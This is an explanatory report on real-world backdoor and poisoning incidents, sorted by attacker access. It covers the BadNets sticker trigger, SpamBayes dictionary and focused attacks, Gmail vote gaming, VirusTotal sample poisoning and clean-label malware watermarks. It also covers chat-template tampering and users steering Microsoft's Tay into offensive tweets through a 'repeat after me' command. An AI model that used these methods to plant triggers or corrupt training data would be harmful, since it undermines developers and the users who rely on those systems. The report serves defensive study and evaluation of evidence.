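# Real-world backdoor and model-poisoning incidents, by the access the attacker had

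## What counts as poisoning, and how much access an attacker can have

Model poisoning means deliberately changing what a machine-learning model learns, or what its files contain, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a concealed kind of poisoning. A backdoored model works normally but misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or some other condition the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers have built many such models in laboratories. The record of attempts outside the laboratory is smaller and harder to interpret. It includes spammers, Twitter users, security companies and artists, and news reports use "poisoned" and "backdoored" for events that have little in common.

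The most useful thing to know about a poisoning attempt is what access the attacker had. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot has to work differently from someone who can log in to the machines a company uses to train it. Security researchers set out their assumptions about access in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

### From training data to published file

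A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. To make a classifier for road signs, a developer collects photographs of signs, labels each one correctly, and runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the correct ones. The developer then measures accuracy on the validation set, which is made up of photographs held back from training. Language models learn in much the same way from text, where the next word of a passage is the correct answer.

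Much training data comes from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders out, whereas people who build datasets often accept data from them. The survey distinguishes two ways to exploit this. In passive manipulation, an outsider puts corrupted data on the web and waits for a developer's software to collect it. In active manipulation, the outsider sends corrupted samples straight to a system that gathers them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Active manipulation is possible because some systems keep learning after release. A spam filter, for example, may update itself from the emails that its users mark as spam.

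When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file, usually alongside settings and sometimes program code. A chatbot's files usually also include a chat template, which arranges the user's message and the operator's instructions into the format the model expects. The developer may then publish the whole package on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. Many people who download a model also fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own examples. An attacker at this stage doesn't need any involvement in the original training, because they can upload a tampered copy of the package to the hub.

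### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example of a backdoor is in *BadNets* (2017), where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of American street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on images without the sticker fell by less than 1%. They inserted the backdoor mainly by poisoning the training set, adding their own images with labels they chose so that the network learned to associate the sticker with a speed limit.

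The Post-it has no effect on a network without the backdoor. Other researchers had designed stickers that fool such networks, but those stickers have to exploit mistakes the network already makes, which limits the patterns that work. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any mark as the trigger, including one too ordinary to attract attention.

Gu and colleagues also defined what the attacker has to achieve. Suppose the victim accepts a model only if its accuracy on the validation set reaches a threshold, a*. Let P(x) = 1 if the input x carries the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not. The attacker needs weights that reach a* on the validation set but, for every x with P(x) = 1, give a different answer from an honestly trained model. The victim tests only the first condition, so unless the validation set happens to include stop signs with Post-its, high accuracy on it is no evidence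 that the backdoor is absent.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor either. When the researchers retrained a backdoored American sign classifier on Swedish signs, the new model performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. A backdoor can therefore pass from a published model to the models that other people build on it.

Many poisoning attacks use no trigger. Goldblum and colleagues call these training-only attacks, since the attacker doesn't need to alter the inputs the finished model receives. The aim may be to reduce accuracy generally or to make the model wrong about one person or product. Such attacks are often easy to notice. *BadNets* cites an experiment in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made a model misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time, and adds that a validation set would probably have exposed the damage.

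Early papers assumed one of two attackers. In most work before 2017, the attacker could supply data but not alter the training procedure. This attacker controlled either a fixed share of the training examples, called the poisoning rate, or some of the inputs to a system that keeps updating. Gu and colleagues instead considered an attacker who trains the model for the victim and can do anything during training, including adding false examples or setting the weights by hand. They considered this attacker because training had become so expensive that people outsourced it or started from a downloaded model. Two days before the deadline of a big machine-learning conference in 2017, the price of renting one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible.

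An attacker who breaks into a publisher's account and replaces a file doesn't fit well under either "trains the model" or "slips in some data", so sorting real cases requires finer levels of access than these two. A survey in *BadNets* had already found that people often obtained pre-trained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a bad one.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What the attacker can do |
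|---|---|
| User access | Use the system as any customer would, and send it messages or feedback that it may learn from |
| Web-data access | Publish text or images that a developer may later collect for training |
| Upload access | Publish a model of their own on a hub, under their own account |
| Write access | Change a trusted publisher's model, software package or account |
| Training access | Change the code, data or weights while the developer is making the model |

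The levels are listed roughly in order of how hard they are to get, which is a poor guide to how much damage each allows. Almost anyone can get user, web-data or upload access legally and for free, but each has its own handicap. A person who plants text on the web must wait for a developer to collect it and cannot control what else goes into the training set. A person with upload access controls the weights completely but must persuade somebody to download an unknown model. Write access removes that difficulty, because the tampered file has the publisher's reputation and existing users.

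Attackers can get write access by stealing passwords or by finding servers that were carelessly left open. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are servers that store packaged software. Outsiders could write to 70% of them. Trend Micro also counted 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. These figures don't show how many attackers took advantage of the exposure.

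Federated learning is hard to place on the scale. Many phones or other devices train a shared model and send their changes to a central server. A participant looks like an ordinary user but has a small amount of training access, because they control their device's data and labels and the update it sends.

### Backdoors in the weights, and other things with the same name

A learned backdoor, such as the one in the sticker example, is stored in the model's weights. Journalists also call a model "backdoored" when its weights are clean and the problem is in code or text packaged with them. The difference determines what an investigator should look for.

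*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists six mechanisms that people confuse: a learned backdoor; instructions planted in an AI agent's stored memory or reference documents; instructions planted in its plugins or configuration; prompt injection, where a clean model obeys hostile text it reads while working; malware in the model's package; and data collection by the company that hosts the service. All six can cause the same loss of data. Only the learned backdoor is in the weights, so replacing the model removes it but may leave the others in place.

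People most often confuse poisoning with malware in model files. Some file formats can carry commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by an American non-profit, a model containing such code may still work as expected. The attack targets the computer and whatever is stored on it, and the model only carries the code. A scanner can look for the malicious command, but a learned backdoor contains no such command because it is spread through numbers that nobody can read directly.

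Altered chat templates fall in between. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a category for changes to templates and similar components, which can give a model hidden instructions without changing its weights. If the instructions appear only when the user's message contains a certain phrase, the result is a backdoor, since the behaviour is hidden and depends on a trigger. But the model hasn't learned this backdoor, and someone who opens the template can read it.

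MITRE's case studies include another hybrid. Researchers took models out of Android apps, attached a small network that recognised a visual trigger, added a rule that overrode the model's answer when the trigger appeared, and repackaged the apps. *BadNets* had described nearly the same design as the intuitive way to build a backdoor, but rejected it because the victim in that scenario dictates the network's structure. An attacker who tampers with a finished app can change that structure.

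MITRE also labels each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the labels as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones. In the July 2026 version of the catalogue, malware embedded in model files and poisoning of training data are both "Realized", and MITRE files Microsoft's Tay chatbot under the latter. Poisoned weights and altered templates are only "Demonstrated". A headline about a backdoored model is therefore more likely to concern malware in the model's files than poisoned weights, the subject of most of the academic literature, though a catalogue's label is weak evidence on its own.

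### Attacks, demonstrations and protective uses

People poison models for different reasons, and the technique alone does not show which. An attack is meant to cause harm or make a profit. A demonstration, such as the Android experiment, is meant to prove a point, usually that an attack would work. A protective use is meant to defend the poisoner's own work or likeness. Goldblum and colleagues describe several protective tools for photographs of faces, though the company collecting the photographs might well call their use an attack. Fawkes alters a picture so that a face-recognition system trained on it cannot match the person, but later work found it ineffective against real-world systems. Its successor, LowKey, became available as a web tool.

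A case of any kind is of little use until four things are clear: whether anyone acted deliberately, whether the corrupted data or file reached a model in actual use, whether anyone measured an effect, and who reported it. It is easy to assume intent wrongly, since a model that repeats a falsehood from the web may have absorbed a common error. Training on poisoned pages may also have no detectable effect.

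Matsuoka grades evidence similarly. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is a released system that shows worrying behaviour without proof of malice, level C is a confirmed incident or a verified malicious artifact, and level D is a claim with no reproducible observation. The grading guards against the common mistake of treating a laboratory result on a model that the researchers themselves poisoned as proof that the original vendor had poisoned it.

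### Who keeps the record

Most first reports come from security companies, which have the staff to find malicious files and a commercial reason to publicise them. Trend Micro announced its registry findings while promoting its research team and its submission to ATLAS, which it said was based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". Vendors' detailed analyses are still often the best evidence available, but their adjectives deserve less trust, as do their totals when they use the number of suspicious files or exposed servers in place of the number of victims.

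ATLAS shares part of this skew. Anyone can propose a case study, but the latest round added more than 20, and the partners Cunningham and Dotter thank for it include the security firms CrowdStrike and Fortinet, several large banks, and Microsoft. The catalogue is meant to teach defenders how attacks proceed, so it lists crimes alongside exercises by companies' own testers and experiments by researchers. MITRE has listed PoisonGPT, a demonstration by a security company, among the "incidents" of 2023. The number of ATLAS case studies is therefore a poor measure of how often people attack models.

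The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, errs in the opposite direction. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and by default excludes proof-of-concept security demonstrations unless harm or a credible near miss followed. An event that a built-in safeguard stops does not usually count as a near miss. Under these rules, the database would not normally include a poisoning attempt that a developer's own filter catches, so it leaves out many of the failed attempts needed to judge how often poisoning succeeds.

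The database also depends on what journalists notice. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that by 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, built from over 3,000 outside reports, and that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note the criticism that reliance on the media limits what the archive can teach about implementation failures. This is a serious gap for poisoning, because a reporter can see that a chatbot said something vile but can seldom tell whether the cause was its training data, its instructions or a user's prompt. Atherton and McGregor add that English-language reporting, prominent companies and spectacular events are probably over-represented, and that a lack of records does not show a lack of incidents.

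Some AI incidents are reported only privately. MITRE (2024) set up a scheme, modelled on one in aviation, through which trusted contributors exchange protected, anonymised incident reports. Companies may disclose more under these terms, but outsiders cannot check the reports. Other incidents are never reported. A good backdoor passes the victim's tests and has no obvious effect until its owner uses it, so the public record is bound to over-represent attempts that were clumsy, easy to notice or announced by the people who made them.

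## Poisoned feedback to spam filters and antivirus engines

Email services retrain their spam filters on reports from users, who can mark a message as spam or move one out of the spam folder. Spammers can open accounts too, so they have the same access as any other user and can send false reports. Antivirus companies face a similar problem because they train malware detectors partly on files that strangers upload.

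Most of the tricks spammers use against filters leave the filter itself unchanged, so they are not poisoning. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) mentions creative misspellings such as "VIagrA", which spammers adopted once filters had learned the usual spelling. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) calls disguising a message in this way an exploratory attack. It uses the term causative attack for one that changes the filter by altering its training data. The paper also separates attacks that let spam through from attacks that block legitimate mail. Blocking legitimate mail helps spammers because people switch off a filter that keeps hiding their real messages, and then they see all the spam.

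### How reports change a word's score

A simple spam filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it suggests spam. Suppose the filter has trained on B spam messages, b of which contain the word w, and on G legitimate messages, g of which contain it. The score is

P(spam | w) = (b/B) / (b/B + g/G)

The formula compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that contains it, so the score does not rise merely because the training set has more spam than legitimate mail. A word equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5.

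If a word appears in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. Suppose an attacker then sends 100 more spam messages containing the word, and users report all of them as spam. The training set now has 1,100 spam messages, and 110 of them contain the word. Because the word appears in 10% of both spam and legitimate mail, its score rises to 0.5, and the filter can no longer use it to tell them apart, even though every report was accurate.

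False reports have the opposite effect. If a word appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones, it scores about 0.91. A spammer who controls enough accounts can send 100 messages containing the word and vote "not spam" on each. The filter then counts the word in 110 of 1,100 legitimate messages, and its score falls to 0.5. In this attack, the spammer supplies the labels as well as the messages.

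These examples add 100 messages to a training set of 2,000. The score depends on proportions, so shifting it by the same amount on a service that trains on 100 million messages would take about 5 million added messages. A spammer with a few accounts can do little against a large webmail provider, which is why attacks on such providers involve so many stolen accounts.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

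SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in their laboratory. It uses the score above with an adjustment for words it has rarely seen:

f(w) = [s / (s + n)] · x + [n / (s + n)] · P(spam | w)

Here n is the number of training messages containing the word, x is a starting guess, and s sets how much weight the guess gets. A rare word's score stays close to the guess until the filter has seen more messages containing it.

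To judge a whole message, SpamBayes picks out at most 150 words with scores far from 0.5. It ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the word in the first example, once the attacker has pushed it to 0.5, drops out of the calculation altogether. The filter combines the remaining scores with a test that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent results:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

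Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are words, and S is H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). If nearly all the words score close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, so H is near 1, S is near 0, and the message score I is near 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message spam if I is above 0.9 and legitimate if it is 0.15 or less. It labels anything in between "unsure", which is nearly as annoying as a wrong answer if the user has to read those messages anyway.

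The researchers assumed a fairly weak attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers, and a victim who would always label the attack emails as spam. The attack needs no false reports, because the messages really are spam. It works only if the victim retrains the filter on incoming mail, and the researchers imagined an organisation that did so about once a week.

Under the formulas, adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score without changing any other word's, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to include every word the victim's correspondents might use. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. They also tried the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups. These included slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacked.

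They tested these attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built on messages from the energy company Enron. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, adding 101 emails made from the Usenet list (a poisoning rate of 1%) caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary list did less damage, but the researchers judged that either list, at this rate, would make the filter useless to most users. An idealised attack containing every possible word soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam.

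One percent of the messages is enough to do this because most words are much rarer than the earlier word, which 100 messages in 2,000 moved only to 0.5. The table applies the unadjusted formula to 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, before and after adding 101 attack emails that contain all three words.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
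|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Less common | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three words start as equally good evidence of legitimate mail. The common one is still good evidence of legitimate mail afterward, but the rare one becomes strong evidence of spam. Names, technical terms and office jargon are mostly rare words, and they also distinguish a person's real correspondence from an advertisement.

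The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because each poisoned email contains tens of thousands of words. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack emails held over six times as many words as the original training set. A filter that refused to train on very large emails would block this version. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and thought an attacker could adapt, but they chose not to explore how attackers and defenders might counter each other over message size.

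The researchers also tried a more discreet version, the focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. In their example, a contractor who wants a client to miss a competitor's bid sends the client spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox, which is 6% of its size, although the paper prints 16%. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification 60% of the time. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample, but the attack is worrying because it need not disrupt mail from other senders, and the client may never learn that the bid arrived.

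### "Not spam" votes from stolen accounts

The SpamBayes work is a demonstration and gives no evidence that spammers did any of this. The best evidence that they poisoned filters comes from webmail, where they had the opposite goal of getting their own messages labelled as legitimate.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) described the practice in *Spam or ham?* and called it vote gaming. Spammers were using bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam arriving in them. The votes mislabelled the messages and protected the internet addresses of the machines that had sent them, so those machines could send spam for longer.

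*Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011), a doctoral dissertation that includes the voting study, reports that spam makes up 90% of email and that networks of compromised computers send over 90% of that spam. A spammer who already runs such a network for sending can also use it for voting at little extra cost. The attacker has stolen the accounts but still has only user access to the filter, because each account can do no more than its rightful owner could.

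Ramachandran and colleagues studied four months of votes from a large, unnamed provider. Their clustering method, which groups accounts that behave alike, detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. A single "not spam" vote looks innocent, since people do rescue real messages from their spam folders. But bots in the same network cannot act independently of one another, as Ramachandran points out in the dissertation, and their coordination shows up when an investigator looks at many accounts together. The researchers report that their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that send spam.

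The reported false positive rate is low, at 0.17%, but its practical effect depends on how many honest accounts the method examines. If it wrongly flags 0.17% of honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would accuse 170,000 innocent people. A provider might reasonably discard those people's votes, which would do them almost no harm, but it should hesitate to close their accounts. The 1.1 million accounts counted are also only potentially controlled by bots, because the clustering method infers bot control from how an account votes.

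Conversable Economist quotes supporting evidence from the economists Rao and Reiley, who credit their colleagues at Yahoo. In four months of Yahoo Mail data from 2009, users who had never voted "spam" cast 63% of all "not spam" votes. This is suspicious, because a person who knows about one button would normally use the other as well. But the 63% doesn't measure fraud, since some honest people delete spam without reporting it and use the "not spam" button only when something like an airline ticket is filtered out. The matching four-month period and the mention of colleagues suggest that this is the same data that Ramachandran and colleagues used, in which case the two figures are not independent evidence.

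Together they make a good case that spammers poisoned votes deliberately and on a large scale, but they don't show how much extra spam got through. A count of suspicious accounts measures only the attackers' effort, and a provider that already distrusted such accounts might have let very little extra spam through.

### Google's account of the attacks on Gmail

Bursztein, who has led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly use the same tactic against Gmail's filter, reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to throw it off. There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

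He calls this model skewing, since the attacker tries to shift the boundary the classifier has learned between good mail and bad. He says it is the most common poisoning attack his team sees. His article is unusually useful as evidence about real attackers because Google was the target, whereas most writing on poisoning comes from people who carried out the attack themselves.

But the account is very short. It doesn't give the number of false reports or of accounts behind them, identify the groups, or explain how Google decided that there were four attempts and not one long campaign. Most importantly, it omits the result, so a reader can't tell whether Gmail's filter got worse, or for how long, or whether Google discarded the false reports before training on them. Bursztein presents the article as an overview that deliberately avoids technical detail, and Google has an obvious reason not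 to tell spammers what worked. The four attempts are therefore good evidence that this kind of poisoning was still going on in 2018, but they don't show how often it succeeded.

Gmail may have been harder to damage than SpamBayes because, according to Bursztein, it combines a large linear classifier with a deep-learning classifier, a reputation system and other techniques he declines to name. A spammer who corrupted one of these would still have to get past the rest. Nelson and colleagues make a similar point about SpamAssassin, another popular filter, which used a learned score as only one part of its decision. They chose SpamBayes partly because it relied on learning alone.

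Bursztein also describes what he calls feedback weaponization, in which the attacker instead wants the system to penalize something legitimate, as the contractor does in the focused attack. In 2017 a group of users on the anonymous message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores to push down its ranking. He also shows an advert from an underground forum on how to "use Google" against a competitor. App ratings may affect a ranking without any model learning from them, so the CNN case is abuse of feedback but not clearly poisoning.

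### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

Antivirus companies accept files from the public, though they don't usually let the public vote on which files are malicious. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which of several dozen antivirus engines flag it. Security companies can obtain the uploaded files and use them to improve their products. An anonymous uploader can therefore send a file to much of the industry at once.

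MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a case, reported by Christiaan Beek of the antivirus company McAfee, in which someone apparently did this with ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to a copy of the original entry kept by Hack Liberty, the samples' code was between 74% and 98% alike, and all of them had the same compile time, the timestamp that records when a program was built. Genuine variants would normally have different timestamps. The investigators concluded that someone had run a single ransomware file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into altered versions. Several antivirus vendors began to classify these versions as members of the ransomware family, even though some of them would not run.

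According to that entry, the uploader had poisoned the machine-learning models used to recognise the family. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study* says more cautiously that the mutants poisoned the dataset behind those models. Vendors had labelled broken files as "ransomware", and such files could well have ended up in a training set. Showing that they harmed a model would require retraining it with and without the mutants and comparing the results, and neither account mentions such a test.

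If a company did train on the mutants, the harm would resemble that of the dictionary attack. A classifier can learn any feature that the labelled files share, even one unrelated to locking a victim's data. It might treat the oddities of metame's output as signs of ransomware and flag harmless programs that share them.

The uploader may instead have been checking whether disguised malware could evade detection. Criminals use tools like metame to disguise malware, and VirusTotal is a convenient place to test the result. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus product for the same purpose. Testing hundreds of disguised copies would leave much the same traces as trying to corrupt a dataset. Some copies didn't run, which counts slightly against this explanation because broken malware is no use to a criminal, but the tool may just have been unreliable.

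There is also little independent support for the case. The original entry lists its source as "None". AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the case as "Ingest Poisoning" and credits McAfee's researchers, but its entry reproduces the ATLAS case rather than reporting a second investigation. On the evidence scale described earlier, the strange files are a fairly solid finding, but the claims about motive and damage to models are much weaker. The case appears often in lists of real-world poisoning, so readers could easily assume it is better documented than it is.

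### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters published a claim by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, that the company had secretly tried to make rival products flag harmless files. Reuters did not name the two employees. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

The alleged method was to take an important harmless file found on many computers, insert code that made it look malicious, and send it anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's engine that learned to detect the doctored file might also detect the similar original, and would then disable a working file on customers' machines. Kaspersky would gain because customers lose patience with an antivirus program that breaks their computers. Kaspersky Lab denied ever having run such a campaign and said it had also been a victim of similar bad files.

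The method is plausible, and an experiment that Kaspersky openly described in 2010 is part of the evidence. The company made 20 harmless files, had its own engine falsely flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten files. Kaspersky presented this as a complaint about rivals who copied its verdicts without checking them. The experiment was a demonstration in the sense used here, and it shows that one company's false label could spread through the industry.

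It cannot show that Kaspersky later did the same thing in secret with files that mattered. The public case for that relies heavily on insiders whom outsiders cannot question, and the company has flatly denied it. A false alarm in a rival's product would not settle it either, since antivirus engines make such mistakes on their own and several parties might want to cause one. Bursztein also warns that the person who seems to benefit from an abuse is not always behind it. Google's team had often seen attackers give fake likes to legitimate content, sometimes to get innocent users punished. The Kaspersky story should count as an unproven allegation.

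It is also unclear how much of this would involve machine learning. A company that copies a competitor's verdict into its own list of known malware has accepted a false label, but it has a poisoned model only if it trains one on the copied labels.

### A backdoor with honest labels

Both antivirus stories depend on somebody giving a file a wrong, or at least doubtful, label. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) examines a clean-label attack, in which the attacker has no influence over labels. This kind of attack fits the antivirus industry, where a company may accept a stranger's file but will decide for itself whether the file is malicious.

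The attacker starts with harmless programs and adds a watermark to each, an unobtrusive set of changes that leaves the program working. The attacker then releases these programs where security companies collect samples, and the companies correctly label them harmless after examining them. A classifier that trains on enough of them learns to associate the watermark with harmless software, which gives it a backdoor. The attacker then adds the same watermark to malware as the trigger, and the classifier lets the malware through.

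The watermark has to consist of features the classifier relies on. Severi and colleagues found these using techniques from explainable machine learning, which estimate how much each feature of a file contributes to the classifier's output. They tested the attack on classifiers for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps, and wrote a tool that watermarks Windows programs without breaking them. The defences they tried could not reliably stop the attack, especially when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones.

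The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also used correct labels, but it ruined the filter for everyone and so was bound to attract attention. With a watermark, the classifier continues to work normally on all other files, but the attacker has to know or guess which features the classifier uses and get enough watermarked programs into the training data. The VirusTotal uploader needed only one ransomware file and a free tool. None of the incidents above involved a trigger, and the extra work would probably not be worthwhile for most spammers, who are satisfied if a campaign runs for a few more days.

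Criminals still use VirusTotal for deception. A June 2026 report on The Hacker News' *VirusTotal* page, based on findings by Check Point Research, describes a campaign to spread a "crypto clipper", malware that replaces a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied with the criminal's own. The campaign abused VirusTotal comments, along with fake reviews and paid articles on legitimate news sites. It was aimed at people, who may be persuaded by such comments that a file is safe. The comments would poison a classifier only if a company used them as training labels.

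### Defences against false feedback

A service can limit how much any one person contributes to the training data. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. He also advises against weighting user-reported mistakes too heavily. A service can also track each reporter's reputation, so that reports from someone with an accurate record count for more than those from a new account. Judging by the Yahoo figure, one warning sign may be an account that votes "not spam" and never "spam", though a bot could easily evade this check by casting a few honest votes against a competitor's spam.

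Caps work badly against an attacker with many accounts. If each of the 1.1 million accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues identified cast one vote, none would exceed any sensible limit, but the filter would receive 1.1 million false labels. Clustering has an advantage here because it looks for accounts acting together, even if no single account looks unusual. Bursztein says that the industry's widespread use of limits on individual accounts is also a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

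Waiting before training on new reports also helps, because it gives a service's investigators time to find compromised accounts and discard their votes. Bursztein recommends being able to delay or halt processing while engineers work out what has gone wrong with a classifier. But spam changes quickly, and a filter trained only on last month's mail will miss some of this week's. Nelson and colleagues assumed frequent retraining for that reason.

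Before releasing a retrained filter, a service can test it in what Bursztein calls a dark launch, where the new filter classifies live traffic without affecting it and engineers check how often it disagrees with the old one. He also recommends a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal messages that any new version must classify correctly. These tests should catch something as crude as the dictionary attack, which makes a filter misjudge a third of legitimate mail. A focused attack could pass them, because the golden dataset is unlikely to contain the competitor's bid. The stop-sign backdoor likewise passed its validation test because the test data didn't include the inputs it affected.

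Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each email before training on it, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter with and without the suspect email, and counted the additional mistakes on the validation set. They averaged the results over five such trials for each suspect. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A cut-off between the two caught all the dictionary emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment small and preliminary. RONI also failed completely to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because those emails affect how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet.

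In April 2008, people who worked on real filters discussed RONI on the SpamBayes mailing list. Justin Mason suggested that it might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something similar, "just intuitively", on the few occasions when he had to train a filter by hand. A careful person would probably refuse to train on an email containing the whole dictionary, but a webmail provider cannot ask a person to look at every message, so it needs to automate that judgement.

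The same paper's other defence leaves the poisoned emails in the training set and changes the filter's thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so a higher threshold might still separate them. The researchers trained a filter on half the data, scored the other half, and used those scores to choose new thresholds. Even under attack, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%, which would leave users to sort most of it themselves.

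To counter weaponized feedback, Bursztein advises against linking complaints directly to penalties. He recommends that services assess whether feedback is genuine and combine it with other signals before acting on it. This would not have stopped the 4chan users from leaving one-star ratings for CNN's app, but it could have prevented the app's placement from depending on those ratings alone.

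## Microsoft's Tay and chatbots that learn from their users

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and talked to people on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its users could only send it messages, which gave them the same access as the spammers who voted "not spam". Within a day Tay was tweeting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay may be the best-known example of poisoning outside a laboratory, but the evidence that it was poisoned is weak, because investigators who traced the offensive tweets found that many merely copied what a user had just typed.

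### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft had advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed what followed in a post on Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of /pol/, a board on 4chan, opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 on the morning of its release. For several hours they sent it abuse more or less at random. This produced some replies they found funny, but Thomas thought it did not poison Tay. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy any message that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/.

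Tay stopped posting just after midnight, after about 16 hours online. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute, which was too many for anyone to check before they appeared.

Microsoft gave two different explanations for the failure. In a statement on 24 March, the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how some people were talking to it. The next day Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (BBC, *Tay*) and said that they had exploited a vulnerability. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points out that Microsoft never disclosed what the vulnerability was. "Coordinated" fits the instructions on /pol/, but on Thomas's timeline the first several hours of abuse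 were fairly disorganised.

Tay came back briefly on 30 March. Fortune (2016) described it as stuck in a loop, talking to itself and several other accounts and tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until its profile went private. This looks like a malfunction rather than a second attack.

### Copying, bad answers and learning

Tay's users poisoned it only if it learned remarks from some of them and then repeated those remarks, or similar ones, in conversations with other people. A chatbot can also post something offensive because a user dictated it, or because the chatbot composed it from material it had before release, but neither requires any change to the model.

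Users dictated a large share of Tay's objectionable tweets. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. The attackers took screenshots of Tay's last reply and left out the command before it, so the remark looked spontaneous. Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he admitted was not random, so his "almost always" is hard to check. The Verge's reporters also searched the tweets and attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* attributed some but not all of the objectionable tweets to copying.

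Ottenheimer calls the repeat function a backdoor. It resembles one because a fixed phrase switches on unwanted behaviour, but no attacker planted it. Thomas guessed that it was a hand-written rule left over from early development, though he had no access to Tay's code.

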